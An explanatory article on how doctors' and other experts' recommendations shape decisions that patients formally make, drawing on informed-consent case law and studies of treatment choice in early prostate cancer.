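# How Expert Recommendations Dominate Decisions That Patients and Clients Formally Make

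## What does it mean for a patient or client to hold the decision?

Patients and clients usually have the right to make the decisions that concern them, and they usually do so on the advice of a professional who knows far more than they do. A patient must agree before a surgeon operates. A client decides whether to accept a settlement negotiated by a lawyer or buy a fund picked by an adviser. In each case the professional makes a recommendation, a statement that one of the available options is the one to choose, and the lay party (the patient, relative or client, who lacks the professional's training) makes the final decision.

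A man's biopsy finds early prostate cancer. He can have the prostate removed, have it irradiated, or choose active surveillance, which means leaving the prostate alone and having regular tests. Surgery and radiation can damage his sexual and urinary function. Surveillance avoids or delays that damage, but he has to live with an untreated cancer. If his tumour is of "favourable intermediate" risk, a step above the mildest class, clinicians should discuss all three options with him, according to the American Urological Association's guideline *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (2022, last amended 2026). His urologist does so and then recommends surgery, and the man agrees and signs the form. He has formally made the decision, but we cannot tell from his signature whether he would have agreed just as readily to surveillance had the urologist recommended that.

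### Informed consent

The law addresses the inequality between doctor and patient through informed consent. A doctor may treat a competent adult only with that person's agreement, and the agreement counts only if the person knew enough to give it. The classic American statement of this rule is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Jerry Canterbury was a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk with pain between his shoulder blades. In 1959 Dr. Spence operated on his spine without telling him that roughly one such operation in a hundred leads to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother had asked whether the operation was serious, Spence had told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. The cause remained in dispute. Spence defended his silence by arguing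 that a warning might deter patients from surgery they needed and upset them enough to spoil the result.

The trial judge had thrown the case out, but the D.C. Circuit sent it back for a new trial. Most American courts at the time judged disclosure by what doctors customarily told their patients, whereas the D.C. Circuit judged it by what the patient needed to know. Under its rule, a doctor must disclose any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to give weight in deciding whether to go ahead. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment. The court allowed exceptions for emergencies in which the patient cannot consent and for patients whom the disclosure itself would harm. It kept the second exception narrow, so a doctor may not stay silent merely because the patient, once told, might refuse.

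British law reached much the same position four decades later, in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk. Serious injury to the baby was much rarer, and the obstetrician believed that if she raised it, every diabetic patient would ask for a caesarean section, which she did not think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, he was deprived of oxygen for part of the next twelve minutes, and he has cerebral palsy.

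The UK Supreme Court adopted the material-risk test and added a second part from an Australian case, under which the doctor must also disclose any risk that she knows, or ought to know, this particular patient would consider significant. The court refused to set a percentage above which a risk counts as material, because a risk's importance depends on the patient's life and on the alternatives. It wanted a dialogue between doctor and patient, so a doctor does not meet the duty by collecting a signature or overwhelming the patient with technical detail. It cited the medical regulator's guidance that a doctor may recommend an option but must not press the patient to accept it. Patients may also decline to hear about the risks.

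Doctors keep considerable power under these rules because they decide which options patients hear about. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a man of 39 who died of a cardiac arrest after his cardiologist had not offered him anti-inflammatory drugs. The court held that a doctor need only describe reasonable alternatives, and that the doctor's professional judgement determines which alternatives are reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports it. In the court's example, if ten treatments are possible and the doctor defensibly rules out six, the patient has a right to hear about the other four but has no claim in negligence over the six.

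These rules govern what the patient knows. They don't limit how much weight an informed patient gives the recommendation, so long as nobody pressures him. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a patient who chooses after hearing the risks has done "exactly what he wanted to do". That follows if he used what he heard to make the choice. But a patient who listens to forty minutes on side effects and then follows the urologist's recommendation without weighing them has still given valid consent.

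### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to make the final decision. Real authority is effective control over what happens, whoever holds that right. Economists make the same distinction when they study owners and managers in firms. *Montgomery* is an unusually clear case of different people holding the two. Mrs Montgomery had formal authority, because she would have been given a caesarean if she had asked for one. But the obstetrician had real authority, because she controlled the outcome by withholding the information she expected would prompt that request.

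Withholding a fact is a crude way to gain real authority, and the courts have now made it unlawful. The man with prostate cancer has all the facts, but his urologist still has the real authority over his treatment if the man would have agreed to any of the three options on the urologist's word. The man keeps that authority himself if he weighs the recommendation against his own dread of surgery or of waiting and finds that he agrees. The two cases look identical to the urologist, and many patients will fall somewhere in between.

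How much this matters depends on the decision. *Mind the gap*, a study of how physicians judge what matters to men with localised prostate cancer, distinguishes clear-cut decisions, where one effective treatment has no major drawback, from decisions in which every option involves a serious trade-off. In the first kind, a patient who simply follows advice probably loses little, since he would most likely have chosen the same treatment himself. The second kind are preference-sensitive, meaning that the best option can differ between two people with the same disease because they value different things. Such choices rest on value judgements as well as medical facts (Ubel, Scherr and Fagerlin, 2017, *Empowerment Failure*). For example, a urologist can estimate how likely surgery is to leave a man impotent, but can learn only from the man how much he would mind.

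Experts can disagree about whether a decision is medically clear-cut or depends on the patient's preferences. *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) studied patients recruited between 2008 and 2012, when American urological guidelines treated both surveillance and active treatment as reasonable for low-risk and intermediate-risk tumours. By 2012, a rival American guideline did not list surveillance as an option for men with intermediate-grade tumours and more than ten years to live. A urologist who followed the rival guideline could regard "have the surgery" as a medical conclusion for these men, but under the urological guidelines he was also weighing side effects against survival on the patient's behalf. The American Urological Association now tells clinicians to recommend surveillance to men at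 low risk, which makes their decision somewhat more clear-cut.

Doctors' disagreements suggest that they do a good deal of weighing before they recommend a treatment. Urologists, who operate, and radiation oncologists, who irradiate, often recommend different treatments for prostate cancer (Clarke, 2023, *Urologists and radiation oncologists often differ in prostate cancer treatment recommendations*). Some of that difference may come from honest disagreement about the evidence, or from greater faith in the treatment they were trained to give. Either way, the recommendation a man hears depends partly on which specialist he sees.

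### Shared decision making

For decades the normal arrangement was paternalism: the doctor decided and the patient went along. Charles, Whelan and Gafni (1999), in *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?*, describe the challenge to it from doctors, patients and ethicists who wanted a partnership. The best-known account of that partnership had come two years earlier from the same three researchers. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, had in mind life-threatening illnesses with several treatments and uncertain outcomes, and they gave shared decision making four characteristics:

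1. At least two people take part, the physician and the patient.
2. Both share information.
3. Both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment.
4. They reach an agreement on the treatment to carry out.

This model requires much more than consent. Under *Canterbury*, the information that matters flows mainly from doctor to patient. Here the patient must also inform the doctor, who cannot help build a consensus around values that nobody has mentioned. The three returned to the model in *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter* (1999), where they separated the steps of a treatment decision and allowed for the approach to change during a visit.

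Later writers turned the idea into a procedure. Gärtner, Bomhof-Roordink and colleagues (2018), in *The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making*, quote a version by Stiggelbout and colleagues in which the professional first says that there is a decision to make and that the patient's opinion matters, then explains the options, then discusses the patient's preferences and helps with the deliberation. In the last step, the two discuss whether the patient wants to make the decision at all. This step is useful because patients want different roles. Ihrig, Maatouk and colleagues (2020), in *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded*, pooled surveys of 7,169 patients and found that 62.2% wanted a collaborative role, 32.4% an active one and 5.5% a passive one.

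Some specialists doubt that a decision can still be shared once the doctor has recommended an option. Scherr and colleagues think it can, if the doctor first finds out what the patient cares about. Their view seems more workable, because a patient who asks for advice and gets only a list of options has not obviously gained any control.

### Measuring who decides

Two simple measures help show who has real authority over a decision. Both compare how often people choose one option, A, over its alternative, B.

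Recommendation gap = P(choose A | A recommended) − P(choose A | B recommended)

Preference gap = P(choose A | A initially preferred) − P(choose A | B initially preferred)

P(choose A | A recommended) is the share of people who choose A among those whose professional recommended A. Both gaps are in percentage points. A recommendation gap of 0 means people choose A equally often whatever the professional advises, and a gap of 100 means they always follow the advice. The preference gap works the same way, with the person's own first inclination in place of the advice.

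In an invented example, 200 men must choose between surgery and surveillance. Before seeing a urologist, half lean towards surgery and half towards surveillance. The urologists recommend surgery to half of the men with each preference and surveillance to the rest, which gives four groups of 50. The last two columns show how many men in each group choose surgery if they decide for themselves and if they ratify the urologist's recommendation.

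| Man initially prefers | Urologist recommends | Choose surgery, deciding patients | Choose surgery, ratifying patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Surgery | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Surgery | Surveillance | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Surveillance | Surgery | 8 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Surveillance | Surveillance | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

Among the deciding patients, 90 of the 100 who wanted surgery have it, against 10 of the 100 who wanted surveillance, so the preference gap is 80 points. Their recommendation gap is only 12 points (56% against 44%). The ratifying patients have a recommendation gap of 80 points and a preference gap of 12. The first and last rows, where the urologist recommends what the man already wanted, are the same for both kinds of patient, so we can't tell from those rows who made the choice.

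### Why neither gap proves cause

Real recommendations usually reflect facts that can also affect the patient's choice, so a large recommendation gap can arise even when the recommendation has no effect. Imagine another 200 men, 100 with aggressive tumours and 100 with mild ones. The urologists recommend surgery to 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. The men ignore this advice, read their own pathology reports, and choose surgery in 90% of the aggressive cases and 10% of the mild ones. Of the 100 men who were recommended surgery, 82 will then have it, compared with 18 of the other 100. The gap is 64 points even though the advice had no influence, because the type of tumour affected both the advice and the choice.

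The usual remedy is to compare only men with similar disease. Scherr and colleagues adjusted for age and for the Gleason score, a grading of the tumour, and still found that recommendations predicted treatment while patients' initial preferences did not. They concede that factors outside their data could have influenced both the advice and the treatment. In one of their recordings, a urologist recommended active treatment to an older man who counted as low-risk by his age and score, because an unusually high share of his biopsy samples contained cancer. The man might well have chosen active treatment because of that result even without the recommendation.

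Patients can also influence what their doctors recommend. If a urologist asked every man what he wanted, recommended exactly that, and every man took it, both gaps would be 100 points. No one could tell from the figures whether the doctor was serving his patients' wishes or the patients would have obeyed him whatever he said. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* describes a later study in which only the recommendation predicted active treatment, yet the men were satisfied and felt little conflict about the decision, perhaps because their doctors had taken their preferences into account. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the doctors did so, since people who are glad to leave the decision to a doctor would also report being satisfied.

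The preference gap is also hard to interpret. A small gap may only mean that people learned something after stating their preferences. The men in the study by Scherr and colleagues stated theirs before they knew they had cancer, and a man who leaned towards surveillance in the abstract may change his mind for his own reasons when he sees his results. A large gap may partly reflect the medical facts, if men with milder disease both prefer surveillance and receive it on medical grounds.

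The question is whether the patient would have chosen differently if the professional had recommended something else. Courts face a similar question when they hear from a patient suing over an undisclosed risk, who must show that disclosure would have changed the decision. The D.C. Circuit distrusted the patient's own answer because it comes after the injury and is little better than a guess, so the court asked what a prudent person in that position would have done. Researchers, unlike courts, can give similar people the same facts, vary only the recommendation, and count how many choices change.

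## How often do patients choose the treatment their doctor recommends?

In two studies of men with early prostate cancer, between 80% and 94% followed the recommendation they received. Underwood, Orom and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple physician recommendations for prostate cancer treatment*, asked men to recall what their doctors had advised. Scherr and colleagues avoided relying on memory by asking men what they wanted before the urology appointment, recording the appointment, and later checking the medical chart for the treatment they received.

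### Four veterans' hospitals

Scherr and colleagues enrolled 257 men at Veterans Affairs hospitals in Ann Arbor, Durham, Pittsburgh and San Francisco. Each man received a decision aid, which explains the options and their consequences and helps people clarify their values. After he read it and before he saw the urologist, a research assistant read him a list of treatments and asked which he thought he might have if he turned out to have cancer. The researchers classed men who named surgery or radiation but not surveillance as preferring active treatment, men who named only surveillance as preferring surveillance, and the rest as neutral.

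Coders then scored how strongly each urologist had spoken for or against each option. The option with the strongest support counted as the recommendation, and a urologist who backed surveillance and active treatment equally counted as neutral. The charts showed which of these treatments 211 of the men received. The neutral row is calculated by subtraction from the study's totals.

| Urologist's recommendation | Men | Had surgery or radiation | Had surveillance |
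|---|---|---|---|
| Active treatment | 118 | 97 (82%) | 21 |
| Neutral | 56 | 14 (25%) | 42 |
| Surveillance | 37 | 2 (5%) | 35 |

The recommendation gap is 77 points. Of the 155 men whose urologist favoured one option, 132 (85%) followed the recommendation. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since most of the urologists recommended active treatment and most of these men had it. If the recommendations had been unrelated to the treatments, but the number of men advised to have each option and the number who had it had stayed the same, about 57% of the men would still have had what their urologist recommended.

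Studies of this kind usually report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Among men whose urologist recommended active treatment, the odds of having it were 97 to 21, or about 4.6. Among men whose urologist recommended surveillance, the odds of having active treatment were 2 to 35, or about 0.06. The odds ratio is the first of these divided by the second, or about 81.

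Much of the association between recommendation and treatment comes from the disease. The urologists recommended active treatment to 110 of 127 men with a Gleason score of 7, the higher of the two tumour grades in the study, but to only 34 of 125 men with a score of 6. After Scherr and colleagues adjusted for tumour grade, age, hospital and the men's own preferences, the odds ratio fell to about 27. That is still very large, but the estimate is imprecise because only two men had active treatment after their urologist recommended surveillance.

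The 85% also somewhat overstates how often men followed their urologist's advice, because the main analysis treated surgery and radiation as one choice. A man who had radiation after his urologist recommended surgery was counted as having followed the advice. The researchers repeated the analysis with the two treatments separated, and their main findings held.

### What the men had wanted

The men's initial preferences did not predict their treatment (p = .80). Peter Ubel, one of the researchers, gave percentages at a conference, apparently from an earlier count of the same project. MDedge's *Physician, know thy patient before recommending treatment* reports that 55% of the 44 men who had preferred surveillance went on to active treatment, as did 54% of another 118 men. The article describes the second group as also preferring surveillance, but they must be the men who preferred active treatment.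 On that reading, men who preferred active treatment were about one percentage point less likely to receive it than men who preferred surveillance.

Patients' preferences did not predict the recommendations either. Urologists recommended active treatment to 28 of the 41 men who had preferred surveillance (68%) and to 72 of the 121 who had preferred active treatment (60%). They recommended surveillance to only two of the 41 men who had preferred it.

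Among the men whose urologists recommended neither active treatment nor surveillance, half (35 of 70) had preferred active treatment beforehand, but only a quarter of those whose treatment is known (14 of 56) had it. Most of these men had just learned that their tumour was of the lower grade, and that news, or the way the urologist explained it, probably changed their minds. Some of the men who followed a recommendation may have changed their minds in the same way, rather than being overridden by their urologists.

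The recordings are better evidence that the urologists gave little weight to what the men valued. Urologists asked about erections or sexual activity in 67% of visits, but they asked how important sex was to the man in only 12% and discussed how his interest in sex might affect the choice in 13%. By contrast, in one recorded visit that Ubel described, the doctor asked his patient whether merely watching his blood test results would unsettle him. The man said it probably would, and the doctor advised against surveillance.

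A few men insisted on their own choice. Scherr and colleagues looked for patients whose treatment was unusual for their age and tumour, and found 11 among the 211. Personal preference explained most of these. One younger man with intermediate-risk cancer chose surveillance against his urologist's advice because he could "not afford to miss work right now".

The study has limits. Most of the 47 urologists were trainees, with an average age of 32, and more experienced urologists might talk to patients differently. Veterans Affairs patients are older, sicker and poorer than Americans in general. Only 32 of the 211 men had preferred surveillance, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of preference. After adjustment, these men's odds of active treatment were about half those of neutral men, but the margin of error runs from one-seventh to double.

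All the men had also read a decision aid, which should have strengthened their own preferences, so patients without one might rely on the doctor even more. *Head to head randomized trial of two decision aids for prostate cancer* similarly found that men who received different aids differed in which treatment they wanted before the visit, but not detectably in which treatment they had received by six months after diagnosis.

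### Do preferences matter when researchers measure them better?

*Identification of Preference "Phenotypes" in Men With Prostate Cancer* (2024), led by the UCLA urologist Christopher Saigal, studied 250 patients who, unlike the men at the veterans' hospitals, already had a diagnosis when they stated their preferences. Before the visit they used software based on conjoint analysis, a market research technique for measuring how much a person cares about each feature of a choice. The features included survival, quality of life and recovery time. The men fell into three groups. One worried most about recovery time and cared least about living longer, another had evenly spread concerns, and the third worried least about recovery and surgical complications.

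The later study mentioned above found that only the doctor's recommendation, not a man's preference group, predicted his treatment. This supports Scherr and colleagues, but sorting 250 men into three groups describes what they want only coarsely. Saigal also sits on the board of the company that makes the software, according to UCLA Health's *Study identifies unique treatment preference profiles in men with prostate cancer*.

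Larger studies have found that patients' values also matter. *Selecting Active Surveillance* (Hoffman, Lobo and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,171 men with low-risk cancer in a Californian health system, 57% of whom had no active treatment in the first year. The odds of going untreated were about eight times higher among men who said their urologist had recommended it. But men who worried about life after treatment were also more likely to go untreated, and men who cared most about controlling the cancer were more likely to have surgery or radiation. Men who knew that observation was an option had more than three times the odds of choosing it.

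For *Determinants of Active Surveillance Uptake in a Diverse Population-Based Cohort of Men* (2024), Xu, Bock and colleagues surveyed 1,688 men with low-risk cancer in metropolitan Detroit and Georgia. After adjustment, men whose urologist recommended surveillance were 6.59 times as likely to choose it, and no other factor was as strongly associated with that choice. But men who hoped treatment would cure them or help them live longer were less likely to choose surveillance. Similarly, Underwood and colleagues found that the odds of choosing surgery were lower among men who gave more weight to side effects and higher among those who gave more weight to removing the cancer.

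The timing of the questions may explain much of the conflict. In the two studies that found no effect of preference, the men answered before they saw the doctor. Underwood and colleagues surveyed men who had already decided, as did Xu and colleagues. Hoffman and colleagues asked what the urologist had recommended, so at least some of the men answered after the visit. A man who has just agreed to surgery on his urologist's advice may well say that getting rid of the cancer matters most to him.

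| Study | Patients | How closely treatment followed advice | When the men stated their preferences | Did preferences predict treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherr and colleagues | 257 at four veterans' hospitals | 85% followed a clear recommendation | Before diagnosis and before the visit | No |
| *Identification of Preference "Phenotypes" in Men With Prostate Cancer* | 250 in routine care | Only the recommendation predicted active treatment | After diagnosis, before the visit | No |
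| Hoffman and colleagues | 1,171 in a Californian health system | Odds of observation 8.2 times higher if recommended | Probably after the visit, for many | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,688 in Detroit and Georgia | 6.59 times as likely to choose surveillance if recommended | After the decision | Yes |
| Underwood and colleagues | 158 at two academic centres | 80% to 94% followed, depending on which doctors they saw | After the decision | Yes |

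This evidence doesn't show that men who rely on their own views choose better. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, men who said they had made the decision themselves chose surgery or radiation more often. About three-quarters of them expected to live longer as a result, which Xu regards as unrealistic for low-risk cancer, according to Healio's *Urologists’ advice factors heavily in choosing active surveillance for prostate cancer* (2024). The article also reports that nearly 85% of men who chose surveillance said their urologist had recommended it. Because this figure leaves out men who received the same advice but chose surgery, it doesn't measure how often men follow a recommendation.

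Treatment choices differ where doctors' recommendations differ, as expected if patients mostly follow advice. Doctors in Georgia were less likely than doctors in Detroit to recommend surveillance (odds ratio 0.64), according to *Specialty differences in treatment recommendations for low risk prostate cancer*, and Xu and colleagues found that men in Georgia were also less likely to choose it. Black men reported a recommendation for surveillance less often than white men (38% against 49%) and chose it less often (51% against 61%). After Xu and colleagues adjusted for recommendations and other factors, race no longer predicted the choice.

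Patients' choices also seem to follow doctors' recommendations as those change over time. Xu told Healio that only 10% of men had chosen surveillance in a smaller study her team ran about ten years earlier, before clinicians accepted it. In another group of patients, the share choosing surveillance rose to as much as 90% over six and a half years. *Patient and Context Factors in the Adoption of Active Surveillance* attributes the choice mainly to urologists' clinical judgement. But the evidence for surveillance also became stronger over these years, and patients could have responded to that too.

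### Trust in the doctor

Patients follow some doctors more readily than others. In *Relationships as Medicine*, Orom, Underwood and colleagues (2016) studied 1,166 men at two cancer centres and three community facilities. The men rated up to five doctors on how much they trusted them, how close they felt to them and how much the doctor let them take part in decisions. The researchers combined these ratings into one scale and checked whether each doctor's recommendation matched the treatment the man received. The odds of a match nearly tripled with each additional point on the scale (odds ratio 2.92).

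Trust may lead men to accept their doctor's advice, but deciding to take the advice may also improve their opinion of the doctor. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the researchers surveyed men after the decision as well as at enrolment.

Trust can also do harm. Among men with low-risk prostate cancer, who are the most likely to receive treatment they don't need, a good relationship with their doctor was more strongly linked to the influence of advice to have surgery or radiation than to the influence of advice to wait. Orom, Cheng and colleagues conclude in *Prostate Cancer Patients’ Quality of Relationship with their Physicians Impacts their Treatment* that efforts to improve the relationship may need to be combined with efforts to reduce overtreatment.

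### When doctors disagree

A patient whose doctors recommend different treatments has to follow one of them or decide for himself. Such conflicting recommendations should be common in prostate cancer. Angela Fagerlin, who co-wrote Scherr and colleagues' paper, has compared the advice that urologists and radiation oncologists gave to the same patients in a shared clinic. She told Clarke that the urologists recommended surgery to 79% of the patients and the radiation oncologists to 57%. The urologists recommended radiation to about a third, and the radiation oncologists to 68%. Either doctor could recommend more than one option, and the two agreed completely for only about a third of the patients.

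Patients seem to notice less conflict than this. Underwood and colleagues surveyed their 158 men after the men had chosen a treatment but before they received it. Of those who recalled recommendations from both a urologist and a radiation oncologist, about 70% said the two doctors had agreed. Some may have remembered only each doctor's first choice. Urologists may also have referred men to a radiation oncologist because they already thought radiation suited those men, in which case the radiation oncologist would naturally agree.

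Men who saw more doctors were more likely to choose something that none of them had recommended:

| Doctors consulted | Chose a treatment nobody recommended |
|---|---|
| Urologist only | 5.7% |
| Urologist and radiation oncologist | 10.0% |
| Urologist and primary care doctor | 11.8% |
| All three | 20.0% |

This is surprising, since a man with three recommendations has more chances to match one of them. Hearing several opinions may give a patient the confidence to form his own, or men who already doubt the advice may seek out more doctors. The numbers are too small to tell. The percentages correspond to about 2 of 35 men in the first row and 3 of 15 in the last, and only about nine men in the whole study reported conflicting recommendations.

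Even so, a second specialist seems to shift the choice. After adjustment for the urologist's recommendation, men who had consulted a radiation oncologist had about a fifth of the odds of choosing surgery, and two and a half times the odds of choosing external radiation, compared with men who had not. The men's most common reason for not considering a treatment was that their doctor had not recommended it (45%), ahead of worry about side effects (31%). A second doctor may therefore influence the choice mainly by adding an option that the patient would not otherwise have considered.

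### Agreement that does not last

A man who agrees to surgery has few chances to change his mind once the operation begins, but surveillance and long-term medicines require the patient to cooperate repeatedly, usually with no doctor present. A patient can accept such a recommendation and then fail to follow it. Researchers call following a recommended treatment adherence, but the term is imprecise. *Relational Attributes Associated with Treatment Adherence* defines it as the extent to which a patient "agrees, participates in, or follows" a treatment regimen, which doesn't separate agreeing to a treatment from following it.

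Active surveillance for prostate cancer depends on repeated biopsies, which many men find painful and worrying. In *Key Determinants Influencing Treatment Decision-Making for and Adherence to Active Surveillance*, Nasseri, Veldwijk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 223 studies. In one study, the share of men who had their scheduled biopsy fell from 81% after one year to 33% after ten. In another, it fell from about 90% in the first year to about 70% in the seventh. About half of men leave surveillance within five years, but many do so because their cancer has progressed, which is what surveillance is meant to detect. Anxiety accounts for only 5% to 15% of departures. Missed biopsies are therefore a better sign than departures that men are going against advice they had accepted.

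Patients follow even less of the advice they get at discharge. In the trial reported in *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, doctors gave each patient an average of 4.55 recommendations. A month later, the patients researchers could follow up had carried out an average of 1.45, or about 32%. Refusal may explain very little of this gap, since patients who remembered more when they left also followed more. Patients whose doctors had learned to structure the information followed 39% of their recommendations, compared with 27% in the comparison group.

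Doctors often don't know when patients stop following their advice. *Adherence to oral second-generation antipsychotic medications in patients with schizophrenia*, an older study, compared doctors' impressions with pharmacy records for 214 people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The doctors believed that 76% of their patients took their medicine at least 71% of the time, but the records showed that only 47% had collected enough to do so. Doctors rated 82 of the 114 patients who had collected too little as taking their medicine well. The records don't show why these patients fell short, but doctors who judged their influence by what patients told them would overestimate it badly.

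A good relationship with the clinician also helps patients keep to their treatment, though perhaps less than simple comparisons suggest. *Potentially Modifiable Factors Associated with Adherence to Adjuvant Endocrine Therapy* reviewed research on the hormone tablets that women take for years after breast cancer. A better relationship was linked to better adherence in 83% of simple comparisons, but in only half of the analyses that adjusted for other factors. Agreement at the visit also has some lasting effect. In *US military veterans’ perceived concordance with their providers regarding persistent physical symptoms*, American veterans with Gulf War illness, a condition of persistent physical symptoms, reported following their treatment plan more closely over the next six months if they had felt that they and their clinician saw the illness the same way (*p* = .03).

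Not every patient who goes without a recommended treatment has rejected it. *Association of geriatric assessment with multidisciplinary treatment recommendations and treatment concordance* compared the treatment older women with breast cancer received with what a team of specialists had recommended. It counted a changed dose or an unfinished course as a mismatch, whether the cause was a side effect or the patient's wishes. Some patients never truly agreed to the treatment, so if they stop, they are hardly reversing a considered decision. *When can cancer patient treatment nonadherence be considered intentional or unintentional?* cites a study in which about a third of patients either expected something different from their treatment than their clinicians did or had not understood its likely side effects.

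Doctors sometimes recommend departing from standard treatment. Standard care for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, used to consist of chemotherapy, then a stem cell transplant, then maintenance drugs, but a third of patients did not have the transplant. Cytryn, Bickell and colleagues (2023), in *What Affects Treatment Underuse in Multiple Myeloma in the United States*, interviewed 29 patients who had delayed or gone without part of this treatment, several with their doctor's support. One patient had dreaded the transplant and was delighted when the doctor said that the cancer was in remission and the transplant could wait. Counting every missed treatment as a decision against medical advice would misclassify this patient, who followed the doctor's recommendation.

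## Does the recommendation itself change the choice?

Most patients have the treatment their doctor recommends, but treatment records can't show how many would have chosen it anyway. Researchers can test this by describing the same illness and treatments to everyone, randomly assigning which recommendation each person hears, and comparing the choices. If the groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the recommendation changed some people's choices.

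Randomizing the recommendation makes experiments somewhat less realistic. Few doctors would choose at random which treatment to recommend to a sick person, so the people in these experiments chose between treatments they were not going to receive.

Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, tested whether a doctor's recommendation changes people's choices even when the best option is obvious. Their web questionnaire gave 102 volunteers medical scenarios in which one treatment was clearly best for the patient's health. The doctor recommended that treatment in some scenarios, recommended against it in others, and gave no recommendation in the rest, which showed what the volunteers preferred unaided. Volunteers were less likely to choose the best treatment when the doctor recommended against it. The scenarios gave them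 enough information to identify that treatment, but some may have assumed that the doctor knew something the scenario left out.

### Advice against a stated preference

Researchers in Germany gave 102 hospital patients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis an imaginary preference-sensitive decision, a choice between two drugs with no obvious right answer. After stating a preference, the patients learned that a fictitious clinician recommended the other drug. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis then switched.

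In the invented example of surgery and surveillance, contrary advice changed the choice of 16% of the men who decided for themselves and 84% of the men who ratified the urologist's recommendation. The patients with multiple sclerosis were much closer to the men who decided for themselves, and the patients with schizophrenia were about halfway between the two groups of men. The difference between the two sets of patients is too large to put down to chance, but they may have differed in many ways besides their illness.

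Patients who switched were less satisfied with their decision than patients who kept to their preference. This suggests that the advice did not simply help them see what they wanted. However, people who cared little for either drug may have been both more willing to switch and harder to please. Some of them might have changed their answer if asked again, even without advice, and the experiment had no group that could show how many.

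In *Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer (2017) tested whether better information makes people less ready to switch. Interviewers asked 897 adults across Germany whether they would have a screening test for an unnamed cancer. About half first read information like that in real leaflets, which gave the benefit as a relative risk and left out the harms. The others read about benefits and harms in absolute numbers. The same benefit can look very different in these two formats. For example, breast screening lowers deaths from breast cancer from about 5 to 4 in every 1,000 women over ten years, which a leaflet can call a 20% reduction or one death fewer per 1,000.

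The participants then imagined their own doctor recommending for or against the test. When this advice contradicted their first choice, 33.1% of people with the ordinary leaflet switched, compared with 16.0% of those with the fuller information. Whether insurance covered the test or people had to pay 200 euros made no detectable difference to how many switched.

Good information therefore halved the influence of the advice. But the researchers had deliberately made the advice poor by having the doctor mention only benefits or only harms and give no numbers. People who had just read the numbers had good reason to discount this advice, and they might have given more weight to a doctor who argued from the same evidence.

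### The timing of advice

Many accounts of shared decision making place the doctor's recommendation after the patient has formed a preference, so that the advice does not influence that preference. A later German experiment tested this order on 208 psychiatric inpatients with schizophrenia or a closely related illness who were about to go home. They chose between two fictitious drugs that were equally effective and differed only in side effects, such as tiredness or a dry mouth. The researchers designed drug A to be less popular, and the doctor's advice always favoured it.

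One group chose without any advice. Another read about the drugs and their doctor's recommendation of drug A at the same time. The last group read about the drugs, made a choice, then read the recommendation and chose again.

In the late-advice group, 49 patients ended up with drug A, compared with 36 in the early-advice group (p = .024). The first two percentages below are estimates based on the published test statistics, assuming the three groups were almost equal in size.

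| Group | Chose drug A |
|---|---|
| No advice | About 42% |
| Early advice | About 51% |
| Late advice, first choice | 32% (22 of 69) |
| Late advice, final choice | 71% (49 of 69) |

On these figures, early advice added about nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size, while late advice added 39. Of the 47 patients who had first chosen drug B, 27 (57%) switched to A.

This surprised the researchers, who had expected early advice to have more influence because it would stop patients from forming their own preference. They suggest that advice carries more authority after the patient has answered, especially from a doctor whom the patient knows and does not want to contradict. They also suggest that people give most weight to what they heard last. Being asked again may matter too, because patients who have named one drug and then learned that their doctor favours the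 other may take the second question as a correction. No group chose twice without advice, so the experiment can't rule this out.

The patients who switched found the advice more helpful than the others did (5.7 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). They also tended to feel that it limited their freedom more (3.9 against 3.0), although this difference could be due to chance (p = .07).

The design has several weaknesses. The researchers dealt out questionnaires from a shuffled pile, which is not strictly random, and an experimenter helped each patient complete one. They had tested the choice of drugs on only 15 patients, aiming for about one in five to prefer drug A. Far more patients preferred A in the main experiment, so for many of them the advice merely confirmed their own choice. The recommendation was also a single written sentence, whereas a doctor who has just asked about a patient's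 preferences would normally discuss them before advising against them. These weaknesses make the result a poor argument for giving advice early, but it does suggest that asking patients what they want protects them very little if the doctor then recommends something else without discussion.

### Open recommendations and hints

In *The impact of a physician’s recommendation and gender on informed decision making* (2020), Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 201 people, nearly all of them university students. They asked participants to imagine having torn a knee ligament, an injury for which surgery and physiotherapy work about equally well for most people. In a video, a doctor explained both treatments, told participants that the decision should depend on their own preference, and then recommended one of the treatments.

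The participants rated their preference from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy). The groups' average ratings did not differ before the video. Afterwards, the average was 3.51 among those who heard the doctor recommend surgery and 5.64 among those who heard the doctor recommend physiotherapy. A female doctor had as much influence as a male one.

The recommendation also changed what people thought of the treatments. Participants who had heard the doctor recommend surgery rated it more favourably than the others (4.35 against 3.39 on a seven-point scale), and recommending physiotherapy had the same effect. Recommendations may also have changed men's views in the prostate cancer studies that asked about their preferences only after they had seen a doctor.

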